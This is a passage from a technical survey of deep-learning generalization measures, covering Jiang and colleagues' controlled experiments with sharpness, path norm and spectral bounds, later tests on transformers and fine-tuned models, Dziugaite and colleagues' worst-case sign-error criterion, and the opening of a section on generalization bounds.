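Another method uses real pictures without labels. Jiang, Nagarajan, Baek and Kolter (2021), whose result Zhang and colleagues summarize, trained the same architecture several times and measured how often the resulting networks disagreed on unlabelled test pictures. The disagreement rate predicted how well the networks generalized. The method would not have qualified for the contest, where entries received a single trained network and no new pictures, but it suits a developer with many pictures and few labels.

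It is not obvious that disagreement should match the error rate, since two networks can agree and both be wrong. A short calculation gives a condition under which the two are equal. Consider a large group of pictures for which 70% of training runs answer "dog" and 30% answer "cat". Two independent runs disagree on such a picture with probability

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

Now suppose that 70% of these pictures show dogs and 30% show cats. A run answers "cat" for a dog with probability 0.3 and "dog" for a cat with probability 0.7, so its expected error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, which is again 0.42. In general, the two rates match if the runs are calibrated, meaning that the share of runs that give an answer equals the share of cases in which that answer is correct.

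The calculation also shows how the method can fail. If only half of the pictures are dogs, the expected error rises to 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.50, but the disagreement is still 0.42. Misleading training examples could even lead every run to make the same mistakes, and disagreement would then be zero whatever the error rate. Checking the calibration requires labels, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

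When calibration holds, it explains why the disagreement rate accurately forecasts the error rate. No one can yet explain why forecasts made with GAN pictures are accurate. But calibration only links the two rates. If a new learning rate lowered both from 20% to 10%, the same calculation would apply before and after the change, and it would not explain why the new learning rate helped.

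## Experiments that vary one training choice at a time

A measure can predict the generalization gap without influencing it, because one training setting can change both. Suppose deeper networks generalize better and also have larger weights. Across networks of varied depth, larger weights will then correlate with smaller gaps because depth is a confounder, even if weight size makes no difference among networks of equal depth. Predictors based on margins or weight statistics may have the same problem, because they rely on networks that researchers produced by varying such settings.

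In 2019, Jiang and colleagues compared 40 complexity measures on thousands of networks. To reduce confounding, they looked at what happened when only one setting changed. A measure of sharpness did best, and researchers have been retesting that result since.

They had considered two more direct approaches. One was to rely on theorems that bound the test error in terms of a measure, but nearly all such bounds are too loose to be informative for current networks. The other was to add the measure to the training loss and see whether reducing it shrinks the gap. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the extra term might make training harder, or ordinary training might already keep the measure low. They therefore settled for correlation across a carefully constructed population of networks.

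### 2,187 networks with the same training loss

Jiang and colleagues trained convolutional networks to classify CIFAR-10 pictures, using three values for each of seven settings: depth, width, batch size, dropout, optimizer, learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Depth, for example, was two, four or eight blocks of layers, and batch size was 32, 64 or 128. Using every combination gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. They ran the whole experiment five times and repeated it once on pictures of house numbers, for a total of more than 10,000 networks.

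They stopped training when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01, not after a fixed number of passes through the data. Some settings make training faster, so after a fixed number of passes some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than others. The training loss, and any measure that reflects it, would then predict the gap. The 2018 margin study did not control for this.

The control was imperfect. Computing the loss on the full training set at every check would have taken too long, so they estimated it from 100 random batches, and the final losses varied around 0.01. Even these small differences had a weak correlation with the gap (τ = 0.149).

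They also left out data augmentation. Networks trained with it often couldn't reach a loss of 0.01, and they tend to generalize better, so a measure could have scored well just by correlating with the use of augmentation. This decision mattered for the later tests of sharpness.

### Ψ, an average over single changes

Kendall's τ compares every pair of networks, including pairs that differ in all seven settings. The coefficient Ψ uses only networks that differ in one. To calculate the part for depth, fix the other six settings, which leaves three networks, one for each depth. Compute τ for these three. There are 3⁶ = 729 such trios, and the average of their τ values is ψ for depth. The other settings work the same way, and

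Ψ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψ₇) / 7

Suppose the networks in one trio have gaps of 14, 11 and 9 points, and a measure gives them 30, 35 and 20. The measure orders two pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so τ for this trio is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

Jiang and colleagues illustrated the difference with a measure that detects only depth. In their population it would have a τ of 0.362, which looks respectable, but a Ψ of only 0.11. Its Ψ can never exceed 1/7, or about 0.14, because it scores zero on the other six settings.

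### Conditional mutual information

Their other test is conditional mutual information, which the 2020 contest later adapted for its score. For a pair of networks, let M be the answer to "which has the larger measure?" and G the answer to "which has the larger gap?". For a set S of known settings, the score is

I(M; G | S) / H(G | S)

H(G | S) is the uncertainty about G that remains when the settings in S are known, and I(M; G | S) is the part of it that M removes. Jiang and colleagues calculated the share of the remaining uncertainty that M removes for every choice of up to two settings, and took the lowest. The reasoning comes from methods for inferring causes from observations, which rule out a direct link between two quantities if their association vanishes once other quantities are known.

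The number of weights, for example, depends only on depth and width, so it adds no information once both are known and scores zero on the test.

### The best and worst of the 40 measures

Four of the measures show the range of results.

The spectral bound comes from a theorem that sets an upper limit on test error. It depends mainly on the product, over all layers, of the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input. The number of weights is a classical indicator of how much a network could overfit.

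The path norm multiplies the weights along each route from an input to an output, squares the products, adds the squares and takes the square root of the sum. In the three-neuron layer used earlier to illustrate reordering, the products are 3, 2 and 2, so the path norm is √(9 + 4 + 4), or about 4.1. Multiplying a neuron's input weight by ten and dividing its output weight by ten leaves the path norm unchanged.

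The last measure is based on sharpness. An algorithm searches for the most damaging change to the weights, limiting the change to each weight in proportion to that weight's size, and finds how large the change can be before training error exceeds 10%. The measure is the inverse of that size, so a sharp network, which passes 10% error after a small change, gets a large value.

| Measure | τ | Ψ | Conditional information |
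|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | 0.036 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | 0.000 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.024 |
| Perturbation size | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.054 |
| True gap plus noise of 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.164 |
| True gap plus noise of 5 points | 0.438 | 0.256 | 0.050 |

The spectral bound ranks networks backwards. It multiplies more factors for deeper networks, which raises the bound, but deeper networks in this population generalized better. More dropout also went with a higher bound and a smaller generalization gap. The reversed ranking could be used as a predictor, but the theorem would not explain why it worked.

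The spectral bound has a higher conditional-information score than the path norm because the score ignores the direction of a correlation. Most of the information in the bound is about depth. The bound removes 22% of the uncertainty about which network has the larger gap when no settings are known, but only 8% once depth is known.

Perturbation size had the highest Ψ of all the measures, and its Ψ was almost the same averaged over the five runs (0.512) as on house numbers (0.517). It came second on conditional information, just behind a variant of the spectral bound (0.054 against 0.056). The result was more sensitive to the stopping rule. When Jiang and colleagues stopped training at a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01, what appears to be the same measure had a τ of 0.361 and a Ψ of 0.256. The path norm did better there, with a τ of 0.389 and a Ψ of 0.345.

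### Comparison with a noisy oracle

The last two rows of the table show a baseline that Jiang and colleagues call an oracle. It is the true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 or 5 percentage points. A measure that matches the 2-point oracle ranks networks about as well as a direct estimate of the gap that is typically off by 2 points.

On Ψ, perturbation size scores slightly higher than the 2-point oracle (0.516 against 0.487). On τ, it scores far lower than that oracle (0.484 against 0.714) and only a little higher than the 5-point oracle. Noise hurts an oracle most when networks have similar generalization gaps, as they often do when only one setting differs. Perturbation size ranks those networks fairly well, but it is much worse for comparing the effects of different changes, such as extra depth and a lower learning rate.

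The difference is large when expressed in labelled examples. At 10% error, the standard error is 2 points for a test set of 225 examples and 5 points for one of 36. A developer choosing among networks that differ in many settings would therefore get about as much help from a few dozen labelled pictures as from the best of the 40 measures.

### What controlled variation can establish

The design is good at exposing failures. A theory that predicts a larger gap from a larger spectral bound has to account for a population in which the opposite holds for each of the seven settings. A high score is harder to interpret, because Ψ does not remove confounding by the setting that varies. Changing only the learning rate, for example, can change both the measure and the gap.

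Jiang and colleagues scored familiar rules of thumb about which value of each training setting gives the smaller generalization gap.

| Setting varied | Rule of thumb for a smaller gap | ψ, rule of thumb | ψ, perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | smaller batches | 0.652 | 0.570 |
| Dropout | more dropout | 0.969 | 0.148 |
| Learning rate | higher rate | 0.733 | 0.762 |
| Depth | more layers | 0.909 | 0.824 |
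| Optimizer | momentum SGD, then Adam, then RMSProp | −0.055 | 0.297 |
| Weight decay | stronger penalty | 0.735 | 0.741 |
| Width | wider layers | 0.171 | 0.269 |
| Average (Ψ) | | 0.588 | 0.516 |

A score that combined the seven rules would have a Ψ of 0.588, higher than any of the 40 measures, without using any information from the trained network. So a measure could do as well as perturbation size just by changing in the right direction when several settings change. The best evidence that perturbation size does more than this comes from the optimizer and width rows, where the rules work poorly, but its coefficients in those rows are also low.

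Conditional mutual information only partly solves this problem, because it conditions on at most two settings at once. Perturbation size removes 17% of the uncertainty about which network has the larger gap when no settings are known, and 5% when the least favorable two are known. These data don't show how much it would remove with three or four known. Conditioning on all seven is impossible in this design, because each run has only one network per combination of settings, which would leave nothing to compare.

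The more basic limit is that Jiang and colleagues changed the training settings but never the measure itself. They point out that a measure results from complicated interactions between data, network and training, so an experimenter can't simply set it to a chosen value. Their causal analysis also assumes that settings affect the generalization gap only through some measure. If dropout reduces the gap in a way that none of the 40 measures captures, the analysis can wrongly identify a measure as the cause when it merely changes at the same time. They describe the method as only a small step towards causal conclusions. Dziugaite and colleagues also objected to the averaging, because a measure can have a good average and still fail completely in some settings.

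### Sharpness in transformers and fine-tuned networks

The idea that flat solutions generalize better is much older than the 2019 study, and so is a serious objection to it. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that rescaling the weights between layers can make a network arbitrarily sharper without changing any of its outputs. Adaptive sharpness avoids the problem by letting each weight change only in proportion to its size:

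sharpness = largest value of L(w + δ) − L(w), where |δᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ| for every weight

L is the training loss, w is the list of weights, δ is the change to the weights, and ρ is a small fraction such as 0.002. If rescaling makes a weight ten times larger, the permitted change also becomes ten times larger, so the result stays the same.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested this definition on newer networks, many of them transformers, which the 2019 study had not covered. The table gives the rank correlation between sharpness and test error. A positive number means flatter networks tended to have lower test error.

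| Networks | Number | Correlation with test error |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 56 | near zero or negative |
| CLIP, an image model, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | no useful correlation |
| BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 50 | at most 0.04 |
| ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 | up to 200 | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of sharpness |
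| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | up to 200 | as low as −0.68 |

(Fine-tuning means further training of an existing network on a new task. For CIFAR-10, the researchers kept only networks with at most 1% training error.)

The BERT networks differed only in their random seed and did almost equally well on ordinary test sentences, so there was little variation for sharpness to predict. On one set of unusual sentences, their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%, but sharpness did not predict these differences either.

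The ImageNet results do not directly contradict the 2019 study, because they concern test error rather than the gap, and many of those networks had not fully fitted their training data. The CIFAR-10 ResNets make a better comparison. Within groups trained with the same augmentation and the same use of mixup (blended training pictures), sharpness correlated strongly with test error. The correlation broke down only when networks with different augmentation were ranked together. In the 2019 study, Jiang and colleagues trained every network without augmentation, so in effect they examined one such group.

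Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness mainly tracks the learning rate, with higher rates leading to flatter networks for both ResNets and vision transformers. In ResNets trained from scratch, a high learning rate often improves generalization, so flatness goes with low test error. In fine-tuning, a high rate can damage the useful features that CLIP already has, and the flatter CLIP networks consistently did worse on drawings, sketches and other unusual pictures. We would expect this pattern if the learning rate were a confounder, since the correlation between flatness and generalization changes sign when the learning rate's effect on generalization does.

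Andriushchenko and colleagues found no support for the weaker claim that very flat networks always generalize, even though some sharp ones do too. If it were true, sharpness could still be useful. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (2023) examined the claim theoretically for several architectures. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), which proposes another definition of sharpness, cites a 2023 proof that flatness can imply generalization, as well as examples of the flattest possible networks failing to generalize.

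Regularization can also reverse the expected link between flatness and better generalization. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that networks trained with weight decay or data augmentation often end up sharper, and that these sharper networks can generalize better. In small artificial tasks, a tighter decision boundary raised sharpness even when the network made no mistakes on new data, so a complicated function may require a sharp solution.

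### Which definition of sharpness

One response to such failures is to look for a better definition of sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues used a simple model to show why no single definition will always work. The model multiplies each input by a coefficient βᵢ and adds up the results. Each coefficient is a product of two weights, which makes the model a minimal neural network. With suitable scaling, sharpness under random changes to the weights equals the sum of the |βᵢ|, and sharpness under the worst change equals the largest |βᵢ|.

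One solution might have coefficients (4, 0, 0, 0) and another (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5). The first is flatter under random changes because its coefficients have a smaller sum (4 versus 6), while the second is flatter under the worst change because its largest coefficient is smaller (1.5 versus 4). A small sum is the better sign of generalization if only a few inputs matter, and a small maximum is better if all inputs matter about equally. The right definition of flatness therefore depends on the data. Even with the right definition, τ was only about 0.8 for 200 such models.

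The size of the perturbation also matters. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined sharpness with a measure of a network's size or complexity. They compared only pairs where one network was lower on both, and measured the contradiction rate, which is how often that network still had the larger generalization gap. Guessing would give a rate of 50%.

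For ResNets without batch normalization, combining the overall size of the weights with sharpness under extremely small perturbations gave a rate of 49.5%. The rate fell to 3.4% when the perturbations were instead random noise with a standard deviation of half of each weight's size. This fits the 2019 result, since perturbation size also depends on changes large enough to cause many training errors. For wide ResNets without batch normalization, none of the 16 combinations tried brought the rate below 27%.

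The low rates leave out every pair of networks on which the two measures disagree, and a developer has to choose between those networks too. Cheng and colleagues also define the gap as test loss minus training loss, and their most dependable complexity measure is the size of the network's output scores. Doubling all the scores doesn't change the network's predictions, but it usually increases the loss on pictures the network gets wrong. The measure may therefore partly predict how confident a network is in its mistakes rather than how many it makes.

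The path norm, which had looked promising in 2019, has a similar problem with definitions and scale. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNets on images of fashion items with training sets of different sizes. With the Adam optimizer, lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm on small training sets from about 0.1 to more than 100,000, although test error barely changed. A measure that combines weight size with tolerance to random perturbations was much more stable. But it gave nearly the same values for digits, fashion items and CIFAR-10, even though the networks' error rates on them differ widely.

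### Recent tests of single changes

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, applied the 2019 method to three kinds of convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They calculated Ψ for the ordinary test images and for images with added noise, blur and other damage. Many sharpness measures had a positive Ψ on both sets of images.

They also used each measure to try to pick the network in a group with the smallest gap on damaged pictures. A score of 0 means picking the best network, and 1 means picking the worst. Two versions of sharpness scored 0.132 and 0.144, compared with 0.178 for accuracy on undamaged held-out pictures and 0.394 for a random choice. The advantage over held-out accuracy is within the margin of error. The network with the smallest gap also may not be the most accurate one.

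How well the measures predicted generalization depended heavily on which setting varied. In networks of the same general design as those from 2019, many measures ranked pairs of networks little better than chance on corrupted images when only the learning rate differed. Rankings were more reliable when weight decay varied. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reports a related difficulty with a sharpness measure that is unaffected by rescaling. The measure predicted generalization across batch sizes, learning rates and optimizers, but on CIFAR-10 it did not consistently rise with the generalization gap as the learning rate changed.

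In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned language models from the Qwen3 and Llama families on four business tasks, varying one setting at a time. Within a given model, dataset and training recipe, loss on held-out examples ranked the quality of the models' work fairly well. Among models with the same held-out loss, flatness did not reliably predict which ones did better work. The Muon optimizer produced flatter solutions on all four datasets, but the quality of the work stayed about the same.

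The 2019 result holds up only for comparable networks. Sharpness, measured with large enough perturbations, can rank convolutional image classifiers by their generalization gap if they share a dataset and an augmentation recipe and have fitted their training data almost perfectly. It does not reliably predict the gap across training recipes or for transformers. Even where the ranking works, sharpness is strongly linked to the learning rate, so it remains unclear whether flatness itself reduces the gap.

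## Judging a measure by its worst failure

The coefficient Ψ averages a measure's performance over many single changes, so a measure can score well even if it gets some changes completely wrong. Dziugaite and colleagues argued in 2020 that "a satisfying theory cannot simply predict well on average". They judged a theory of generalization by its weakest prediction across the whole range of experiments it is meant to cover, and none of the 24 measures they tested met this standard.

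### From average error to robust error

The standard comes from distributional robustness, a field of statistics concerned with predictions that hold up when conditions change. An environment in this study is a pair of training settings that differ in one respect, such as a depth of two blocks of layers against three, with everything else equal. The measure has to predict which setting gives the larger generalization gap. Its sign-error in the environment is

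sign-error = ½ × average of [1 − sgn(G′ − G) × sgn(C′ − C)]

where G and G′ are the gaps of two networks, one from each setting, and C and C′ are the values of the measure. The function sgn returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The average runs over random seeds. A measure that always picks the right network has a sign-error of 0, one that always picks the wrong network has a sign-error of 1, and a tie counts as ½.

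The robust error is the largest expected error in any environment of a chosen family F:

robust error = maximum over e in F of (expected error in e)

Suppose a measure is always right in nine environments and always wrong in a tenth. Its mean error is 10%, but its robust error is 100%. A second measure that is wrong 20% of the time in every environment has a mean error and a robust error of 20%. The first measure is therefore better by mean error but worse by robust error. A coin flip is wrong half the time in every environment, so its robust error is 50%, which is also lower than the first measure's.

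### Twenty-four measures and 1.6 million pairs

Dziugaite and colleagues trained convolutional networks with every combination of the settings below, using ten random seeds for each. This gave 10,000 runs, of which they discarded 300 that did not fit the training data closely enough.

| Setting | Values | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | five, from 0.001 to 0.01 | 4,000 |
| Depth | 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 blocks | 4,000 |
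| Width | five, from 200 to 400 filters | 4,000 |
| Training-set size | 6,250, 12,500, 25,000 or 50,000 pictures | 3,000 |
| Dataset | CIFAR-10 or house numbers | 1,000 |

Each environment pairs ten runs of one setting with ten of another, which makes 100 pairs, so the 16,000 environments give 1.6 million pairs. Both totals count each change in both directions, such as depth 2 to 3 and 3 to 2. As in the 40-measure study, training stopped at a cross-entropy loss of 0.01 and used no data augmentation. Most of the 24 measures were versions of measures from that study, divided by the number of training examples so that they could reflect changes in that number.

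The measured gaps contain sampling error because they come from test sets of 10,000 pictures. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore counted a pair of runs only if their gaps differed by about 2 percentage points or more, and they gave more weight to pairs with larger differences. They dropped an environment if too few pairs remained.

All 24 measures had a robust error of 100%, meaning that in at least one environment, each measure predicted the wrong direction on every seed that counted. Some measures were still reliable in a large majority of environments, so Dziugaite and colleagues looked at each type of change separately.

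### Results by type of change

Changes in training-set size were the easiest to predict. More training data usually shrinks the gap, and most measures correctly fell. Dividing by the number of examples helps, but a measure can still rise if the rest of its formula grows faster. One measure multiplies the squared weight sizes of all the layers. If the squared size of each of six layers grew by 15% when the training set doubled, the product would rise by a factor of 1.15⁶, or about 2.3. That would outweigh the division by twice as many examples, so the measure would increase even though the gap shrank. Some measures of this kind did rise with more data, mostly in networks with two blocks and the smallest width. Nagarajan and Kolter had found the same problem in 2019 with an analysis designed for the purpose, whereas the search for worst cases found it automatically.

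The effect of depth was much harder to predict. All 24 measures had a robust error of 100%, and many failed in most environments. The main measures that did better came from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of networks with randomly perturbed weights. One of these, magnitude-aware flatness, resembles the perturbation size from the 40-measure study but uses random noise instead of the most damaging change to the weights. It did well when depth changed from three blocks to four, less well from three to six, and failed completely from four to five. The noise filter removed every environment for the change from five to six.

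Almost all the failures of magnitude-aware flatness under changes of depth occurred on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly. No measure predicted the effect of depth on that dataset much better than a coin flip, even on average. On the house-numbers dataset, the path norm predicted the effect of every change in depth that passed the filter. Across all types of change, every measure still had a robust error of 100% on house numbers, but many were nearly always right in 90% of the environments.

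The results for width rest on little evidence. Only 328 of the 4,000 environments passed the noise filter, because width made almost no difference to the gap. Across those 328, every measure had a robust error close to 100%. The widest networks had only twice as many filters per layer as the narrowest, and all the networks had far more weights than they needed to fit the data.

When the learning rate changed, measures based on the size of the weights did better than the rest, though this does not mean that any of them was reliable at every learning rate.

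Dziugaite and colleagues could also describe individual failures precisely. One PAC-Bayes measure combines the overall size of the weights with their tolerance to noise. On images of house numbers, it made more than a negligible error in only ten of the environments where depth changed. All ten involved the two largest widths, the two lowest learning rates and the smallest training set. A theorist can investigate a failure this specific, which an average would have hidden.

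Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether the measures could predict the size of the generalization gap. For each measure C, they fitted a formula aC + b, with a at least zero, to minimize the largest mean squared error across 1,000 combinations of settings. Many measures did better than a constant forecast, and those based on flatness and the path norm were among the best. The measures had similar average errors but differed more in their worst errors. The forecasts had an advantage because they were tested on the same 1,000 combinations used to fit the formulas.

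### A support vector machine with rescaled weights

A measure can be useful and still fail under some changes, and Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with a support vector machine. This classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts one class if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative. In symbols, it predicts the sign of w · x, where x is the input and w the list of weights. Training chooses the shortest w for which

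y (w · x) ≥ 1 for every training example

where y is 1 or −1, depending on the class.

If the two training points are (2, 0) in the positive class and (−2, 0) in the negative class, training gives w = (0.5, 0), because 0.5 × 2 = 1 and any shorter w would break the condition. The length of w is 0.5, and each point lies 2 units from the boundary. If the points were (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), training would give w = (2, 0), which has length 2, and each point would lie only 0.5 units from the boundary. In both cases the distance is 1 divided by the length of w, so short weights indicate a wide margin.

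This is why the length of w can appear in a bound on the test error. For a given number of training examples, the bound grows with the length of w multiplied by the radius of the data, so it is low when the margin is wide compared with the data's spread. It doesn't depend on the number of inputs, so it can explain why a support vector machine generalizes equally well when researchers give it many more inputs. A bound based only on the number of weights can't explain that, but it is enough when there are far more training examples than weights. The same classifier may therefore have more than one valid explanation, each suited to different conditions.

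Dividing the trained weights (0.5, 0) by ten leaves the sign of w · x unchanged for every input, so the classifier makes the same predictions and has the same test error. But the length of w falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and the formula now gives a much smaller error bound. This bound is not valid because the new weights break the condition used to derive it. The length of w was informative only because training had fixed its scale. It is an effect of the data and the training rule, and changing it afterwards does not affect the error.

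Many networks with normalization layers effectively produce the same outputs whatever the scale of their weights. Zhang and Louis prove that training a network with this property at a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay gives the same predictions at every step as training it with an exponentially rising learning rate and a matching schedule of weight decay. The weights can have very different sizes in the two runs, so a measure that depends on their size can grow by orders of magnitude while the test error stays the same.

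Dziugaite and colleagues ask a measure to predict reliably within a carefully chosen family of environments, which in effect states where a theory is supposed to apply. They do not conclude that a measure that fails under some interventions is worthless. Requiring a measure to survive every conceivable intervention would exclude the length of w, which predicts well as long as nobody deliberately changes the scale.

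### The link between robustness and causation

Robust prediction is closely connected to causation. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) credits the economist Trygve Haavelmo with first formalizing the idea that a model that predicts an outcome from its direct causes keeps working when someone intervenes on the other variables. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, conversely treats the search for causes as a search for predictions that remain stable across different conditions.

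Suppose an outcome Y equals a cause X plus random noise with a variance of 1, and Z is a copy of Y. In ordinary data, Z predicts Y perfectly, while X predicts it with a mean squared error of 1. If an experimenter shifts Z by s without changing X or Y, the error from Z becomes s² and the error from X stays at 1. If s can be as large as 10, the worst-case error is 100 for Z and 1 for X, so the cause has the lower robust error.

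The result depends on how strong the interventions are. If s never exceeds 0.5, the worst-case error for Z is only 0.25, and the copy has a lower robust error than the cause. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) notes that anchor regression, a statistical method for such cases, gives the best worst-case predictions for a class of shifts of limited size. A measure that passes every test in a limited family may therefore still be only a correlate of generalization.

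This theory also does not match the 24-measure experiment, because it concerns interventions on the variables used for prediction. Here that would mean changing the path norm or the flatness directly, but Dziugaite and colleagues changed the learning rate, the depth and other settings. They say they do not claim to identify causes. They do argue that if one could observe every possible intervention on the settings, any causal explanation would have to be robust, so the method could at least narrow down the candidates.

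A partial cause of the gap can still fail this test. Suppose the gap is the sum of A and B, and a change of width lowers A by 1 point and raises B by 2. The gap grows by 1 point although A fell, so A predicts the wrong direction every time. But A is still a cause of the gap, and lowering it alone would shrink the gap. A robust error of 100% therefore shows that a measure isn't a complete explanation, but it could still be part of one.

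Two measures that merge sharpness and complexity into one number scored only 0.360 and 0.398 in the 40-measure study. Cheng and colleagues got better results by keeping the two quantities separate, which suggests that merging them loses information.

### Whether the worst case is too harsh

In the published peer reviews of Dziugaite and colleagues' work, one reviewer could not see why the worst case should be a better summary than the average, and after reading the reply still considered the standard "only poetically justified". Another thought the worst-case standard should probably become the norm for papers that propose bounds, once suitable benchmarks exist. The reviewers disagree partly because the right summary depends on its purpose. A developer who wants to choose well most of the time has good reason to care about the average, but a theorist who claims that flatness explains generalization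 has to account for the environments where flatter networks generalize worse.

The maximum error may partly reflect noise, since the largest of thousands of estimates may be large by chance. Dziugaite and colleagues recalculated their results without the noise filter and found that filtering lowered many of the average errors but left the maximum unchanged. This is somewhat reassuring, but the filter only deals with noise in the measured gap. The measure itself also varies from seed to seed, and the 100 pairs in an environment come from only 20 runs.

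Suppose two runs of one setting have unusually large gaps, and only the 20 pairs that match them with the ten runs of the other setting pass the filter. A measure that assigned values at random would get all 20 pairs wrong if it gave those two runs the lowest values of the 12, which has a 1 in 66 chance of happening. A few hundred such environments would produce several complete failures by luck. If all 100 pairs passed the filter, the chance of a complete failure would be only about 1 in 185,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for failures that cluster, such as those of magnitude-aware flatness on CIFAR-10, but one isolated failure is weak evidence against a measure.

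The choice of environments matters even more. Adding environments to a family can raise the robust error but never lower it, so a measure tested on thousands of changes will tend to look worse than one tested on a few dozen. The robust error also depends on how finely the researchers divide the experiments. When Dziugaite and colleagues treated every change from depth 2 to depth 3 as one environment, regardless of the other settings, the robust error of magnitude-aware flatness fell well below 100%. They consider the finer division more informative because pooling hides failures.

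A reviewer objected that the results might have been quite different with only two values for width. This is true, but averages also depend on which networks are compared. The reviewer also remarked that the number of weights was the best measure on average. This measure is divided by the number of training examples, so it falls when the training set grows. When only the learning rate changes, it ties, with an error of 50%. Its average could be much worse in a population with more changes of depth and fewer of training-set size.

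Researchers in related fields have had the same problem. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tried selecting settings by their worst result over several control tasks. For one algorithm, the worst result often came from the same task, balancing a pole on a cart, so that task largely determined the choice and small improvements on another task did not affect it. Similarly, in the study of the 24 measures, a new measure that corrected 99% of another measure's failures would still have a robust error of 100%.

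One remedy is to require success in most environments instead of all. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) proposes this for classifiers that must work on new kinds of data. Dziugaite and colleagues report a similar figure, the error that a measure does not exceed in 90% of environments. For a measure that is always right in 95 of 100 environments and always wrong in the other five, this figure is 0% and the robust error is 100%, so reporting both is more useful than reporting either alone.

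*Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization* (2024) instead adds a penalty for the difference between the worst and best environments. This would work badly for judging a measure by its worst failure, because a measure that is wrong in all ten environments has no such difference and would score better than one that is wrong in only one.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, in *robust generalization measures*, accept that any useful theory has a limited scope, and their experiment was limited too. They used one type of convolutional network and one optimizer, without dropout or weight decay. They avoided networks with shortcut connections because it is unclear how many of the bounds apply to them. Their averages are not directly comparable with those of the 40-measure study, which used dropout in most networks, kept the two datasets separate and had no noise filter. They published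 their code and the records of all their runs, so readers can compute other summaries.

### Later tests of the standard

*Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (Vakanski and Xian, 2021) applied the criterion to networks that classify breast tumors in ultrasound images as benign or malignant. Vakanski and Xian trained 140 networks at seven depths, with between 68,000 and 152 million weights, and compared 25 measures. Many measures again had a sign-error of 100% for at least one pair of depths. Magnitude-aware flatness did best overall.

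The success of magnitude-aware flatness depended on how the networks were trained. In the first experiment, training continued until the error on training images was only 1%, and the measure had a τ of 0.49 with the generalization gap. Vakanski and Xian then trained networks on a smaller dataset in a more usual way, with dropout, batch normalization and early stopping (ending training when performance on held-out images no longer improves), and the τ changed to −0.37. Shallow networks now fitted their training images poorly, which gave them small gaps and high test errors. With test error as the target, τ was 0.38. A robust error computed only over changes of depth in the first experiment would not have predicted this reversal.

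In 2026, Nakai and colleagues used sign-errors to check measures that already correlated well on average. For one type of network tested on damaged pictures, many measures had average sign-errors near or above 50% when the learning rate changed, and much higher errors in some environments. They recommend checking a measure on the setting a developer plans to vary. They also stress that neither correlations nor sign-errors reveal a causal mechanism.

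Zhang and Louis also object that this test checks only the direction of a change. If a new learning rate raises the test error by 3 points and the measure by a factor of a million, the measure still gets a perfect score. The noise filter makes this worse by removing the cases where the test error hardly changes. A good measure should hardly change in those cases either, but the sign-error doesn't check this.

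They therefore propose a score for how much a measure varies among runs with nearly the same test error, after allowing for variation between seeds. The path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures vary a lot. In one run with the Adam optimizer, the path norm rose from about 0.01 to 1 during training and kept rising after the network had fitted all its training images. The number of weights scores as almost perfectly stable, but only because training doesn't affect it. A good measure therefore also has to move in the right direction when the test error changes.

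## Mathematical theories that derive test error

A proof about test error derives a conclusion from assumptions about the data, the network and the training procedure. It therefore gives a reason for the conclusion and the conditions under which that reason applies, while a regression fitted to a population of models provides neither. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) add in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that a meaningful theorem predicts behavior in a wide range of conditions and can guide the design of new systems.

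Most of these theorems are too weak to explain the accuracy of real networks. A calculation for very wide networks does better because it predicts the test error itself rather than an upper limit on it.

### What a generalization bound guarantees

A generalization bound is a theorem of the form

test error ≤ training error + complexity term

that holds with high probability over the random draw of the training examples. If the right-hand side is no better than the error of random guessing, the bound is vacuous. A guarantee that a network makes at most 130% mistakes is true but useless.

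Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses a bound that takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose we pick a network before seeing any data and test it on n examples. The probability that its measured error is too low by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Training picks the network after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to cover every candidate. We therefore give each candidate h a weight P(h) in advance, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow it a share P(h)δ of a total failure probability δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to P(h)δ and solving for t gives

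test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

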